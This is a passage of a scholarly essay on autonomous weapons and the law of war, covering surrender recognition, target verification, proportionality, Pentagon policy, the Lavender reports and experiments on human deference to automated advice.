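Sparrow grants for the sake of argument that machines may become good at telling military targets from civilian ones, and asks whether they could also recognise that a target has surrendered. He sees no reason in principle why they couldn't, since humans can, but in 2015 he expected that recognising surrender would remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

One of his reasons is perception. A machine can find a soldier by recognising what is in the picture, but to recognise surrender it has to work out what the soldier is doing, for instance that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands. His other reason is context, because the signs of surrender vary and the machine would have to interpret what people intend by them. Machines have become much better at perception since he wrote. His point about context holds up better, because a better camera does not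 help a drone determine whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to talk.

Wood thinks Sparrow and other critics exaggerate the problem. Under the treaty a soldier must *clearly* express his intention to surrender, so his enemies have no duty to guess it. The accepted signs, such as laying down arms and raising hands, are visible patterns, and Wood says machines can recognise them reliably and some weapons already do. His reading of the law is sound, but his evidence about machines is thin. He cites two 2015 articles about South Korean sentry guns, and says only that people claim the guns can recognise several signs of surrender.

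Tests of drones that respond to gestures have had more encouraging results, but these may not carry over to the battlefield. *Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation based on Deep* describes a rescue drone that recognises when someone is waving for help or cancelling the request, and reports 99.09 per cent accuracy on test data. The people in such a test want the drone to understand them and know which gestures it expects. A wounded soldier may not know which gestures the drone recognises, or be able to lift both arms.

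High scores of this kind can also come from the way researchers divide their data. Varga (2026) examined a gesture-recognition system for which Liu and Szirányi had reported near-perfect accuracy. They had split individual video frames at random between training and testing, so pictures of the same people ended up in both sets. The test showed that the system could recognise familiar gestures made by people in its training data. It did not measure how well the system would recognise gestures made by anyone else, which would almost always include an enemy soldier who wants to surrender to a drone.

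Engineers could give soldiers an electronic surrender beacon so that the weapon would not have to recognize gestures. Sparrow considers this and two other proposals, requiring human permission before each attack and limiting the weapon to certain targets or places, and concludes that none would entirely solve the problem. A beacon protects only soldiers with a working one, and an army has reasons not to give its troops a device that makes surrender easy.

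A weapon's inability to recognise surrender matters more the longer the weapon is in the air. An artillery shell cannot recognise surrender, but it lands so soon after firing that hardly anyone has time to surrender. Sparrow accepts that the same reasoning can excuse an autonomous weapon that strikes shortly after launch. The inability is much harder to defend in a drone that circles for hours, because people have plenty of time to surrender.

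Even a perfect gesture recogniser would fail the surrendering soldier on the road, who gave himself up by telephone.

### Libya and Ukraine

Reports of autonomous weapons killing people often confuse terminal guidance with target selection. In terminal guidance, a human chooses the target and the software steers the drone onto it. In target selection, the software also chooses the target, and only this makes a weapon autonomous.

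The best-known case that may have gone further is from Libya. In March 2021, the UN panel reported that drones and autonomous weapons had hunted down troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, along with their supply convoys, as they retreated from Tripoli the year before. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, as one of the autonomous weapons, and said these weapons had been programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

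The panel did not say that any particular Kargu-2 had selected its own target, or identify anyone whom one had killed, though many news reports took its account to mean that a robot had killed a person on its own initiative for the first time. A drone that can attack without a data link may be attacking a vehicle that its operator marked before losing contact. The report is reasonable evidence that a weapon with this capability was present on a battlefield in 2020, but weak evidence of what it did there.

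Terminal guidance spread in Ukraine because both armies jam radio signals, and a pilot flying a small attack drone often loses the video link in the last seconds, as the drone drops towards its target. With guidance software, the pilot can mark a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still clear, and the drone keeps following it after the link fails. A human has selected the target, though the software may still drift onto something else. Wood describes how increasingly autonomous systems are widely used in many roles in this war, which is compatible with humans having chosen most of the targets.

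The defence-industry figure who told *New Scientist* about killings by drones without human oversight claimed more than this. He may well have been in a position to know, but people in the industry have an interest in making its products appear advanced, so his claim needs independent support.

Video of an attack would seldom show whether the pilot marked the target or the drone found it by itself, because the drone's last few seconds of flight look the same either way. To find out, an investigator would need the drone's software, its settings and a record of the operator's commands, which armies have good reasons to keep secret.

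The most important missing evidence is a count of the errors. There is no public record from either war of how many people autonomous weapons selected, how many of those were civilians or wounded, or how often a weapon correctly held its fire. The formula for the village needs a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and no army has published either for a weapon that selects people.

### Machines compared with soldiers

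The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that critics should compare robots with human soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that a robot might follow the law of war better than soldiers do, though he doesn't claim it would be perfect. A soldier who sees the man with the rifle may shoot because he is afraid or because he lost a friend that morning. Under stress, he may also see what he expects to see. A robot has no such feelings, and it can wait until the man opens fire because it doesn't need to protect its own life.

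To show how soldiers behave, Arkin drew on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About a tenth said that they had mistreated civilians, for example by kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, repeats the survey's most often quoted finding, that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

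These figures weaken any argument that assumes soldiers obey the law, but they are mostly about cruelty and loyalty, not mistaken identity. A soldier who kicks a civilian usually knows that he is a civilian. A robot would not kick him out of anger, but it might mistake his broom for a rifle, and the survey did not measure whether soldiers or robots would make that mistake more often. To find out, someone would have to show soldiers and software the same footage, including civilians, medics and surrendering troops, and count the errors of both. None of the tests described above that involved people or vehicles included soldiers for comparison.

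Arkin's point about waiting is stronger, because it changes what the machine has to recognise. Wood proposes a similar rule for civil wars, where fighters and civilians look alike. He admits that telling them apart is practically impossible for humans and machines alike when nobody is fighting. A cautious weapon would treat everyone as a civilian until it detected someone using a weapon against its own side or protected people. It would miss lookouts, and spotters who direct mortar fire by telephone, but it would seldom attack anyone the law protects.

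Near a front line this rule is probably right, since almost everyone shooting at the troops there will be a fighter. It is less reliable in the village, where a man may shoot at a thief or a looting soldier and still be protected from attack. The rule also excludes many attacks that the law allows, and commanders may not want a weapon that has to let the soldier on the road reach his post.

#### Whether critics ask too much

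Wood argues more broadly that critics demand more of autonomous weapons than the law demands of anyone. The law forbids indiscriminate attacks, and it requires the attacker, not the weapon, to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. Nobody expects a bomb or a grenade to tell a soldier from a cleaner. The law also doesn't expect every attacker to notice every wounded man. Infantry clearing a trench can hear a soldier screaming and must spare him if he can no longer defend himself, but the pilot of a fast jet attacking the same trench cannot hear him. The law judges each of them on the information reasonably available at the time.

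Wood illustrates this with an enemy headquarters in a city, where five to ten civilians work alongside the soldiers. The attacker could drop a bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons moderately well. The drone sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five of the civilians. He concludes that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too, and that the attacker would ordinarily have to choose the drone because it does less harm.

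Wood argues that the drone makes no choices in the legal sense. Whether the attacker uses the drone or the bomb, he is aiming at the headquarters and knows that some civilians will die. Many people will still feel that it matters whether the cleaner dies because he happens to be near a target or because a drone picks him out and shoots him. But it is hard to justify a law that favours the bomb when it kills twice as many civilians.

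Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and one of the earliest critics of autonomous weapons, wrote in 2010 that no robot or AI system had what it needed to distinguish combatants from civilians. His claim is now out of date with respect to sensors. He also objected that programmers have no usable definition of a civilian, because Additional Protocol I defines civilians only as people who do not belong to certain categories of fighter. Better cameras do not solve that problem, which is why designers resort to using rifles and uniforms to identify combatants.

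The ICRC replies to the case for such weapons that people in war move and behave in so many ways that a general profile written in advance is unlikely to cover every sign that someone is protected. It also points to the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm of drones that could not recognise surrender or wounds might keep striking until everyone was dead, and the army that sent it might break that rule even if every victim had been a soldier. Wood largely agrees. He accepts that an autonomous weapon must have at least some means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless its user limits it, for example to a single strike, so that the question cannot arise.

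The ICRC concludes that a treaty should ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, while Wood concludes that commanders should judge each use by what the weapon can and cannot do. His headquarters example is persuasive, but it depends on two assumptions that will often be false. The first is that the attacker knows roughly how many civilians the drone will kill, which would require error rates measured in conditions like those inside the building. The second is that a bomb would have been lawful anyway, so the drone can only reduce the harm. On the country road there is no headquarters to bomb, and if the man is the herdsman, the lawful alternative to sending the drone is to leave him alone.

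## What a commander decides when deploying an autonomous weapon

When a commander sends an autonomous drone to search the country road, nobody knows whether it will find the soldier or the herdsman. Lawyers have already reviewed the weapon, senior officials may have approved it, and a higher headquarters has set rules for when its units may use force. The commander still has to decide whether to activate this weapon in this place tonight, and within what limits. After that, there may be no further decision that a human has to make.

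### Legal review of the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers assess the weapon's expected use rather than any particular strike, so a commander can still use an approved weapon unlawfully. For example, a rifle passes easily, but soldiers can shoot civilians with it.

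An autonomous weapon is harder to review because so much depends on how its software behaves. The ICRC holds that the law already prohibits weapons that their users cannot reliably direct at specific military objectives. A weapon whose software keeps learning after activation may fall under this prohibition, since nobody can predict what it will do. A lawyer reviewing the drone would need its error rates for herdsmen, medics and surrendering soldiers, measured in conditions like those in which the army plans to fly it. The same classifier can be tolerable in a front-line district emptied of civilians and dangerous in a village, so it will often be sensible to approve the drone for some uses only.

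Article 36 does not bind the United States, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of the reviewers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He reissued the guidance in November as a "corrected copy" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days may be enough for a gun that shoots down drones, because its mistakes mostly destroy machines. For a weapon aimed at people, it would be enough only if testers had already measured the relevant errors, because lawyers cannot measure them without tests.

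### Senior approval in the United States

As a second check, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it goes to the troops, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised guns that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles.

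The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop attacking or get further input from an operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers have to examine it again.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of the statute, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, and explain the reason for it and how long it should last.

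The directive requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders and operators have to exercise judgement about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but nobody has to approve each strike. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe American practice so far, but it is misleading about the directive, which expressly covers autonomous weapons.

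In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the 2023 text by 3 September and a review every year. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language article that relays a *Washington Post* report. The 2023 text stays in force until a revision replaces it.

It is hard to predict what a revision would change. The memorandum is meant to speed up AI adoption, but it also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A drone that flies beyond the reach of its data link would fit that definition poorly. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or curtailed the judgement of commanders and operators.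 Outsiders have little information on which to base a prediction, because the Pentagon has said hardly anything about which weapons have been through the review (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

### Rules of engagement and legal advice

A commander using an approved weapon must still follow the rules of engagement, which are a higher command's instructions on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. These rules can be stricter than the law, often for political reasons. For instance, a headquarters might forbid autonomous attacks within a kilometre of any village, or require an operator to watch the weapon throughout. But the rules cannot permit what the law forbids, so a commander who follows them can still break the law by launching a disproportionate attack.

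Before deciding, the commander may consult a military lawyer. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. The commander may launch the drone even if the lawyer warns that it cannot recognise surrender, but will have to explain why if something goes wrong. If the lawyer sees no objection, the commander still has to judge whether the attack is lawful.

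For an ordinary air strike, the lawyer can ask what is in the building, but for the drone, the lawyer has to ask what else in the search area might match the target profile and whether anyone has tested that.

### Who plans or decides

Article 57 places most of its precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They can be of any rank, so a lieutenant who picks the search area and launches the drone has planned and decided upon the attack. Switzerland declared when it ratified the Protocol that these duties bound only commanders at battalion level or above, but it withdrew the declaration in 2005.

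With an autonomous weapon, several people contribute to what would once have been one decision. A staff officer who chooses tonight's target profile is planning an attack. So is a general who orders drones to patrol a sector, even if a sergeant activates them. An engineer who trained the classifier three years ago was not planning any attack, although the engineer's mistakes may kill people in this one. A contractor who adds a new type of lorry to the weapon's target library on the eve of the mission, at the commander's request, is a harder case, but that work looks a lot like planning. (Whether any of them could be convicted over a mistaken strike is a question of criminal responsibility, with tests of its own.)

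Article 57 does not specify who has the duty to cancel an attack. The United Kingdom declared on ratification that the duty extends only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. That is reasonable for bombers and artillery. But if a commander chooses a drone with no data link, that choice leaves nobody able to cancel the attack after launch.

### Limits on area, time and target type

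Because the commander cannot choose the individual target, they can only set the conditions under which the weapon will attack. The ICRC wants states to restrict the types of target, the duration, area and scale of the operation, and the situations in which the weapon is used, and to require human supervision. A careful commander would set such limits even without such a rule, because they determine how many opportunities the weapon has to make a mistake.

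Suppose the drone hunts an army lorry, and a relief agency drives the same model. In a valley of 100 square kilometres, a relief lorry turns up once every 100 hours on average. If the lorries arrive independently and at a steady rate *r* per square kilometre per hour, the chance that at least one enters an area *A* during a time *T* is 1 − e^(−*rAT*). With these invented numbers, *r* is 1 in 10,000, and the chances are as follows:

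| Search area | 1 hour | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 0.1% | 2.4% | 7% |
| 100 km² | 1% | 21% | 51% |

The risk depends on the search area multiplied by the flight time, so a commander who halves the area can leave the drone up twice as long at the same risk. Real relief lorries travel in convoys along roads, so the drone would meet them less often than the table suggests, but several at a time. The commander can also reduce *r* by choosing a different target type, such as an armoured vehicle that no relief agency owns.

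Where an autonomous weapon is sent can matter more than anything its software does. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* investigation, human operators directed the drone towards the station, and its software then appears to have selected the propane tanks. The software's role is probable rather than certain, because the account rests on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and investigators who examined the wreckage. If the account is right, humans exposed everyone at the station to an attack before the software selected a target.

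### The four parts of the duty to verify

Limits reduce the risk of a wrong strike, but they do not discharge the duty to verify. Sari divides that duty into four parts:

1. **Gathering information** about a possible target.
2. **Assessing its reliability.**
3. **Legal characterisation**, which means judging whether the facts make the person or object a lawful target.
4. **Individuation**, which means confirming that the thing about to be struck is the thing characterised.

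Suppose an informant tells an army that rebels are firing mortars from the third farmhouse past the bridge. His report and some drone footage are information. An intelligence officer assesses their reliability, partly by asking whether the informant has a grudge against the farmer. The next step is legal characterisation: a house that fighters use as a mortar position is a military objective. The pilot then has to find the third farmhouse. If there are two bridges, the attack can kill a family in the wrong house even if every earlier step was correct.

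Experienced soldiers also fail at individuation. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger describes a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in on his platoon, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts may well have been accurate, but they showed only that enemy fighters were near, not that they were where his men were aiming.

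#### A radar hunter and an image-guided bomb

Sari maps the four parts onto two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons, the Harpy and the SPICE-250, which show how much the division of labour can vary. The Harpy is a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area, detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives onto a radar that matches. The SPICE-250 is a glide bomb with a camera. In its usual mode, the crew chooses a particular target before release, so the bomb is not autonomous. It also has an automatic mode, in which software trained on images can find a target of a given type near the aim point. In the table, both weapons are assumed to pick the individual target themselves.

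| Part of the duty | Weapon modelled on the Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff collect enemy radar signatures and likely positions before launch; the weapon picks up signals in flight | Staff supply images and a target area; the camera films the scene in the last part of the flight |
| Assessing reliability | Staff judge whether any civilian radar has a similar signature; the weapon measures only how close the match is | Testers measure the classifier's errors beforehand; the weapon computes a confidence score |
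| Legal characterisation | Humans, before launch, for the whole class of radar | Humans, before launch, for the whole class of vehicle |
| Individuation | The weapon alone | The weapon, or an operator watching through a data link if there is a signal and enough time |

With both weapons, humans decide which targets are lawful, and this works because the targets belong to classes that are military by nature. Every radar that guides the enemy's anti-aircraft missiles is a lawful target, whoever operates it. A human can make that judgment once, at headquarters, with a lawyer and plenty of time. The weapon then only has to find a member of the class, which is a purely factual task.

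If the commander gives the image-guided bomb a profile of ordinary lorries, a judgement about the class cannot establish that every lorry in the valley is a lawful target. A lorry is a military objective only while the enemy uses it or intends to use it for military purposes.

The two designs also have different weaknesses. The radar hunter rarely mistakes a tractor for a radar, but it cannot detect people standing next to the antenna. The bomb's camera can see bystanders, though its classifier is easier to fool.

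#### A weapon aimed at people

The information that matters most never reaches the sensors of the drone over the road. Sari observes that an autonomous weapon can process far less information than a headquarters can. Staff at a headquarters can phone the village, listen to intercepts or find out who took a call from a surrendering soldier. The drone has only a camera and whatever its users loaded that afternoon. It can estimate how likely it is that the man has a rifle, but it cannot check whether an informant was lying about him.

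The comparison with the radar hunter fails on legal characterisation, because not every man with a rifle is a lawful target. "Enemy soldier in uniform" comes much closer to describing only lawful targets, and at a front line that civilians have left, a commander could reasonably make most of the judgement in advance. But even there, any soldier may surrender or be wounded after launch, and then the law protects him. Someone or something has to apply the law again at the moment of the strike, so part of the characterisation takes place on the drone instead of at headquarters.

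A commander can avoid some of this by naming one person whom analysts have already identified as a rebel leader and loading his photograph. Humans then do the first three parts, and the weapon has to recognise him. He can still surrender, though, and a false match would kill someone whom no human had considered.

Ramos argues that machines can compute but cannot judge. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, but not in close ground combat, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. His examples support the point about characterisation, since the child would look the same in each case. They are weaker evidence that a human would do better, because his own platoon shot the wrong people despite having every advantage he could have asked for. He accepts that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might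 have changed the outcome. Such software would have helped with reliability and individuation while leaving the decision to him.

### Can a commander verify in advance?

The radar hunter may fly for hours before it finds anything, and lawyers disagree about when the duty to verify targets must be fulfilled. The ICRC holds that before activating a weapon, commanders must ensure that every strike it might carry out would comply with the law, whoever or whatever triggers the strike, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits. It therefore argues for banning autonomous weapons aimed at people, because people's status and protection can change so quickly.

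Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual person or object the weapon will attack. At activation, the commander has a category and a search area, but no particular target. Nobody can confirm that a radar is the one described until a person or machine has found it. Sari concludes that the commander cannot fully meet the duty at activation, and that it continues until the target has been identified.

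Article 57 requires those responsible to verify "the objectives to be attacked". This most naturally means the actual objectives, which supports Sari's position. The ICRC can reply that, in its view, activation starts the attack, so the duties that precede an attack must be met before activation. But Article 57 includes a duty to cancel an attack, so it applies during an attack as well.

#### Three cases

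Suppose a commander sends the radar hunter over an empty stretch of desert for two hours, after intelligence staff have checked that no civilian radar has a similar signature. Both views allow this attack, though they describe it differently. The commander can judge beforehand that every likely strike would be lawful, which satisfies the ICRC. The weapon's match then completes the verification that Sari requires.

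Now suppose the drone is hunting army lorries in the valley. The staff have watched for a week and seen only army lorries there. Forty minutes after launch, a relief convoy enters the valley in the same model of lorry, having received the enemy's permission that morning. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen this, the commander seems to have done what the ICRC asks. Sari would also require somebody to verify these particular lorries. On that view, if the camera could have read the relief agency's markings but the commander left that function switched off, the army did not do everything feasible.

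In a third case, the drone searches for uniformed soldiers along a trench for six hours. A commander can easily foresee that someone might try to surrender. Unless the weapon can reliably detect a surrender, the commander cannot say that every possible strike would be lawful, and the ICRC would forbid the launch. Under Sari's approach, a good enough weapon might be able to complete the verification at the trench. That approach is therefore more permissive in this case, or can become so if its users lower their standard for "good enough".

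#### What each view has to explain

No commander can judge "all possible strikes", taken literally. An artillery officer cannot rule out that a child will run into a field while the shell is in the air, and the law does not forbid artillery for that reason. The ICRC avoids this problem by asking commanders to account only for reasonably foreseeable changes. However, that does not cover changes nobody foresaw, which become more likely the longer the weapon stays in the air. In a 2021 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study that Sari cites, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac left open how long an assessment made before activation remains valid.

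Sari's view has a different difficulty. If the duty continues after launch and no human can see what the drone sees, it is unclear who is carrying it out, since software has no legal duties. One answer is that the commander verifies through the drone's software, much as a commander might rely on a scout's report. But then the commander needs good grounds, before launch, for trusting the software to make the kind of distinction required. This restores much of what the ICRC demands, except that the commander judges the weapon's competence instead of every target.

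The two views are therefore closer in practice than they first appear. Under either, a commander who launches a weapon without knowing how well it recognises its targets has not done everything feasible to verify them. Sari's reading fits the text better and explains why an operator with a working video link has to keep watching. The ICRC's reading protects better against a commander who would launch first and leave verification to an untested machine. The views differ on whether software may ever complete the legal part of verification, which depends on whether the law reserves such judgements to humans.

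### Proportionality after activation

Civilians may be standing beside even a perfectly verified target. Sari points out that the proportionality rule applies to attacks on lawful targets, so verification has to come first. If verification is incomplete when the commander activates the weapon, the proportionality judgement is incomplete too, because the commander does not yet know which radar the weapon will find or who will be near it.

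A commander can sometimes avoid this problem by assuming the worst case. If attacking the least valuable radar in the class would be proportionate even with the most civilians who could plausibly be nearby, every other strike would be too. This test is easy to meet at sea or in an empty desert. In a valley with farms, the worst case might be a family of five beside an old radar that the enemy hardly uses, and the attack would fail the test even though most of the likely strikes would be lawful. The commander then has three ways to deal with proportionality after launch.

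#### Return to a human

The weapon can send its picture to an operator and wait for a decision. The operator may know that the radar protects tonight's bombing targets, or that the offensive in which the radar mattered has been called off. A person then still weighs lives against military advantage and can be asked about that judgment afterwards.

It also requires a data link, and armies often want autonomy because the enemy jams their links. The transmission may reveal the drone's position, and the target can drive away while the operator is deciding. The workload can also be too high for one operator. If 50 drones each find one possible target every ten minutes, a single operator receives 300 requests an hour and has 12 seconds for each. The army would have to employ more operators or send fewer drones.

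Governments disagree about whether to require a person to check targets that AI identifies. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which cites the *Washington Post*, reports that at talks in Geneva in September 2026, US and Russian diplomats removed a draft provision requiring such a check for certain targets before a strike. US targeting doctrine is moving in a similar direction. A revision approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

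#### Automate the judgement

The weapon can itself estimate the harm and compare it with a limit. In the simplest version, it counts the people within the blast radius, and the commander sets a maximum for each kind of target before launch. The limit might be zero for an old radar and two for the command vehicle of a missile battery. The commander therefore judges how many lives to risk for each kind of target, and the software applies that judgment.

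The commander's limits can go out of date, because they depend on what each target was worth at launch. If the two sides agree on a local truce an hour later, destroying the command vehicle may bring almost no advantage, but the limit will still allow two deaths. The count of people nearby can also be wrong, because a camera cannot detect people in a cellar. It will tend to be too low in towns, where an accurate count matters most.

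More advanced software could also estimate the military advantage, using live reports from the battlefield. It would then account for the truce, provided the reports reached the drone. But there is no agreed scale for comparing the value of destroying a radar with that of a child's life. Software trained on past strikes would also learn whatever trade-offs earlier commanders had made, including the unlawful ones.

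#### Break off

The commander can instead program the weapon to abandon the attack whenever civilians may be harmed. If the expected civilian harm is zero, the software doesn't need to estimate military advantage, because there is no harm to weigh against it. This approach works without a data link, and the sole question left to the machine is a factual one, whether civilians may be harmed.

This means the army gives up attacks on important targets that the law would allow, and an enemy who learned of the program could protect a missile battery by parking it beside a farm. Using civilians as shields is unlawful, but it would prevent the attack every time. The weapon also needs somewhere safe to go if it doesn't attack. A drone that can land and fly again loses only time, but a glide bomb has to come down somewhere within a minute or two.

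A rule to break off the attack when civilians are present protects them only as well as the weapon can detect them. As with red crosses, weak evidence should be enough to stop the attack, and the weapon should treat any place its camera cannot see into as occupied. A weapon that homes in on radar signals and has no camera cannot follow this rule, so its commander has to rely instead on choosing an area where nobody lives.

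For weapons that can see, it seems better to combine methods than to rely on one, so that the weapon breaks off by default but an operator can authorise the strike if the link works and the target is worth the risk. The army then misses some lawful attacks when the enemy jams the signal, but jamming never makes the weapon carry out a doubtful strike automatically. Over the country road, the drone would hold its fire while the school bus passed the enemy soldier. It could attack him once the bus had gone if he was still in the open and had not raised his hands.

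## What human approval adds: a check on errors and someone to hold responsible

Suppose the drone over the country road must send its picture to an operator before it can fire. She looks at the man with the rifle and presses a button to approve the strike. Because the strike needed her approval, she had a chance to notice that the man was a herdsman. If she missed it, an investigator at least knows whom to question.

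An army can have one of these benefits without the other. An operator with 12 seconds for each picture will probably fail to recognize many of the herdsmen, but her name will still be in the log as the approver. A second computer program that caught nine in ten mistakes would be an excellent check, but no court could try it. People who want a human to approve every strike often have both benefits in mind, although the evidence for each is quite different.

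### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 people as targets and is wrong about 100 of them. A careful reviewer rejects 60 of the wrong proposals and 90 of the 900 right ones. She approves 850 people, including 40 mistakes, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to just under 5. Another reviewer, given the same 1,000 proposals, checks only that each target is a man. If the only women are ten of the people wrongly proposed, he approves 990 people, including 90 mistakes. His review lowers the error rate only to about 9 per cent, though the army could truthfully say in both cases that a human had approved every strike.

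A reviewer who sees only the drone's picture may well repeat the drone's mistakes. To catch them, she needs information the drone lacks, such as news of the surrendering soldier's phone call, and enough time to get it.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published an account of Lavender, an AI-based system that the Israeli army had been using in Gaza to identify people to kill (Fortune, 2024). Lavender was a decision-support system that marked people as suspected militants, and officers decided whether to bomb them. The case therefore provides evidence about human approval, but little about autonomous weapons.

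According to the excerpt in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the system had chosen someone. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male, and called the staff a "rubber stamp". The army reportedly knew that the system made what it regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

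The journalists relied on anonymous intelligence officials. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover gives the number of potential targets as 37,000. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the whole list in about five working weeks. If the 10 per cent error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were wrongly included, though these accounts do not establish how many of them the army attacked.

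The army disputed much of this. An article in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports about AI failures, quotes the army's reply that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify targets. The army also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Nover notes that it did not deny that Lavender existed.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* article of December 2024, they argue that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important human decision was choosing that level, which resembles approving a deployment more than approving a strike. An officer could also have taken only 20 seconds to decide even if an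 official rule required independent checks, since soldiers do not always follow rules.

Later accounts have sometimes confused the system's error rate with the error rate among the people officers approved as targets. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an article from a law-of-war centre at West Point, states that hurried approvals led to a 10 per cent error rate. In the original report, 10 per cent was the system's own error rate. The rate after approval could have been lower if the officers caught some of the mistakes, but none of these accounts gives that figure. It would hardly have been lower if the officers checked only that the target was a man.

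### Patriot missiles and an Iranian airliner

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The organisation's practice of defaulting to the automated settings made things worse.

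A more alert soldier might have saved one of the aircraft. But if a unit routinely trusts the automatic settings, its crews will tend to trust them even when the settings are wrong.

People can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

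Incidents like these can't show how often human approval fails, because the news rarely covers crews that correct a machine's mistake. To estimate the failure rate, researchers have to introduce mistakes deliberately.

### Experiments on deference to machines

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine, and algorithm aversion is unjustified distrust of one. Horowitz and Kahn looked for both in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile. In most trials, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

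Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the trials in which they received advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most easily swayed. The researchers estimated that the chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures measure influence rather than error, since changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right.

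#### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier trials, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of all the trials analysed, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the chance of following it, estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

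The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, hardly better than chance. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

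Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of the trials. Some people may have distrusted the algorithm, and others may have been confident in their first answer, but the experiment could not separate the two. Either way, an operator who ignores good advice may let an enemy through or shoot down an airliner.

#### A robot that guessed

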